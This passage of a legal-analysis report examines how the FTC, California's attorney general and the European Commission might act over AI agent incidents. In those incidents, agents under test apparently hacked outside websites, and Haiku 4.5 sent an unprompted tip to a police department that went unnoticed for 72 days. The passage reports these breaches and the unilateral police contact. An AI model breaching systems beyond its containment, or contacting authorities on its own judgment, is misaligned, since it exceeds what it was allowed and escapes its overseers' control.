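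The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is the regulator most likely to ask about the tip. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

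The investigation began in the summer, before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the tip can't have caused it. A request for documents on safety incidents could still cover the tip.

The FTC would have trouble building a case on the tip alone. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The tip went to a police department and injured nobody. Deception is a more promising theory, but the case would have to rest on something false that Anthropic told the public, not on what Haiku 4.5 told the police. If the company had advertised that it checked its agents' work daily, for example, its failure to notice the tip for 72 days would be good evidence against it. Even then, the FTC usually can't collect a fine for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It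 would seek an order restricting the company's future conduct, with penalties if the company broke it.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September. The inquiry concerned the breaches at Hugging Face and the Australian health website, and California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuit involves the tip or Anthropic. Bonta could also investigate Anthropic because it is based in San Francisco, but he would need a law that the tip might have broken, and SB 53 almost certainly isn't one.

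In the most recent development, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the European Commission would open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents as soon as that month. Fischer and Presta had written a few days earlier that the AI Office had already opened an investigation of OpenAI after finding the company's disclosure about Hugging Face inadequate. They may have meant the preliminary questioning that The Next Web described in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

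Some lawyers mentioned in the same Next Web article argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before its release, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic can say that they never meant their hacking tests to affect the real world. The Commission can answer that the agents did reach it, and that a developer shouldn't gain an exemption because its containment failed.

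Anthropic would have a much weaker claim to the exemption over the tip, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025 and the company deliberately ran the test on live websites. The Commission's difficulty would be that the tip doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident, even if the Act applies.
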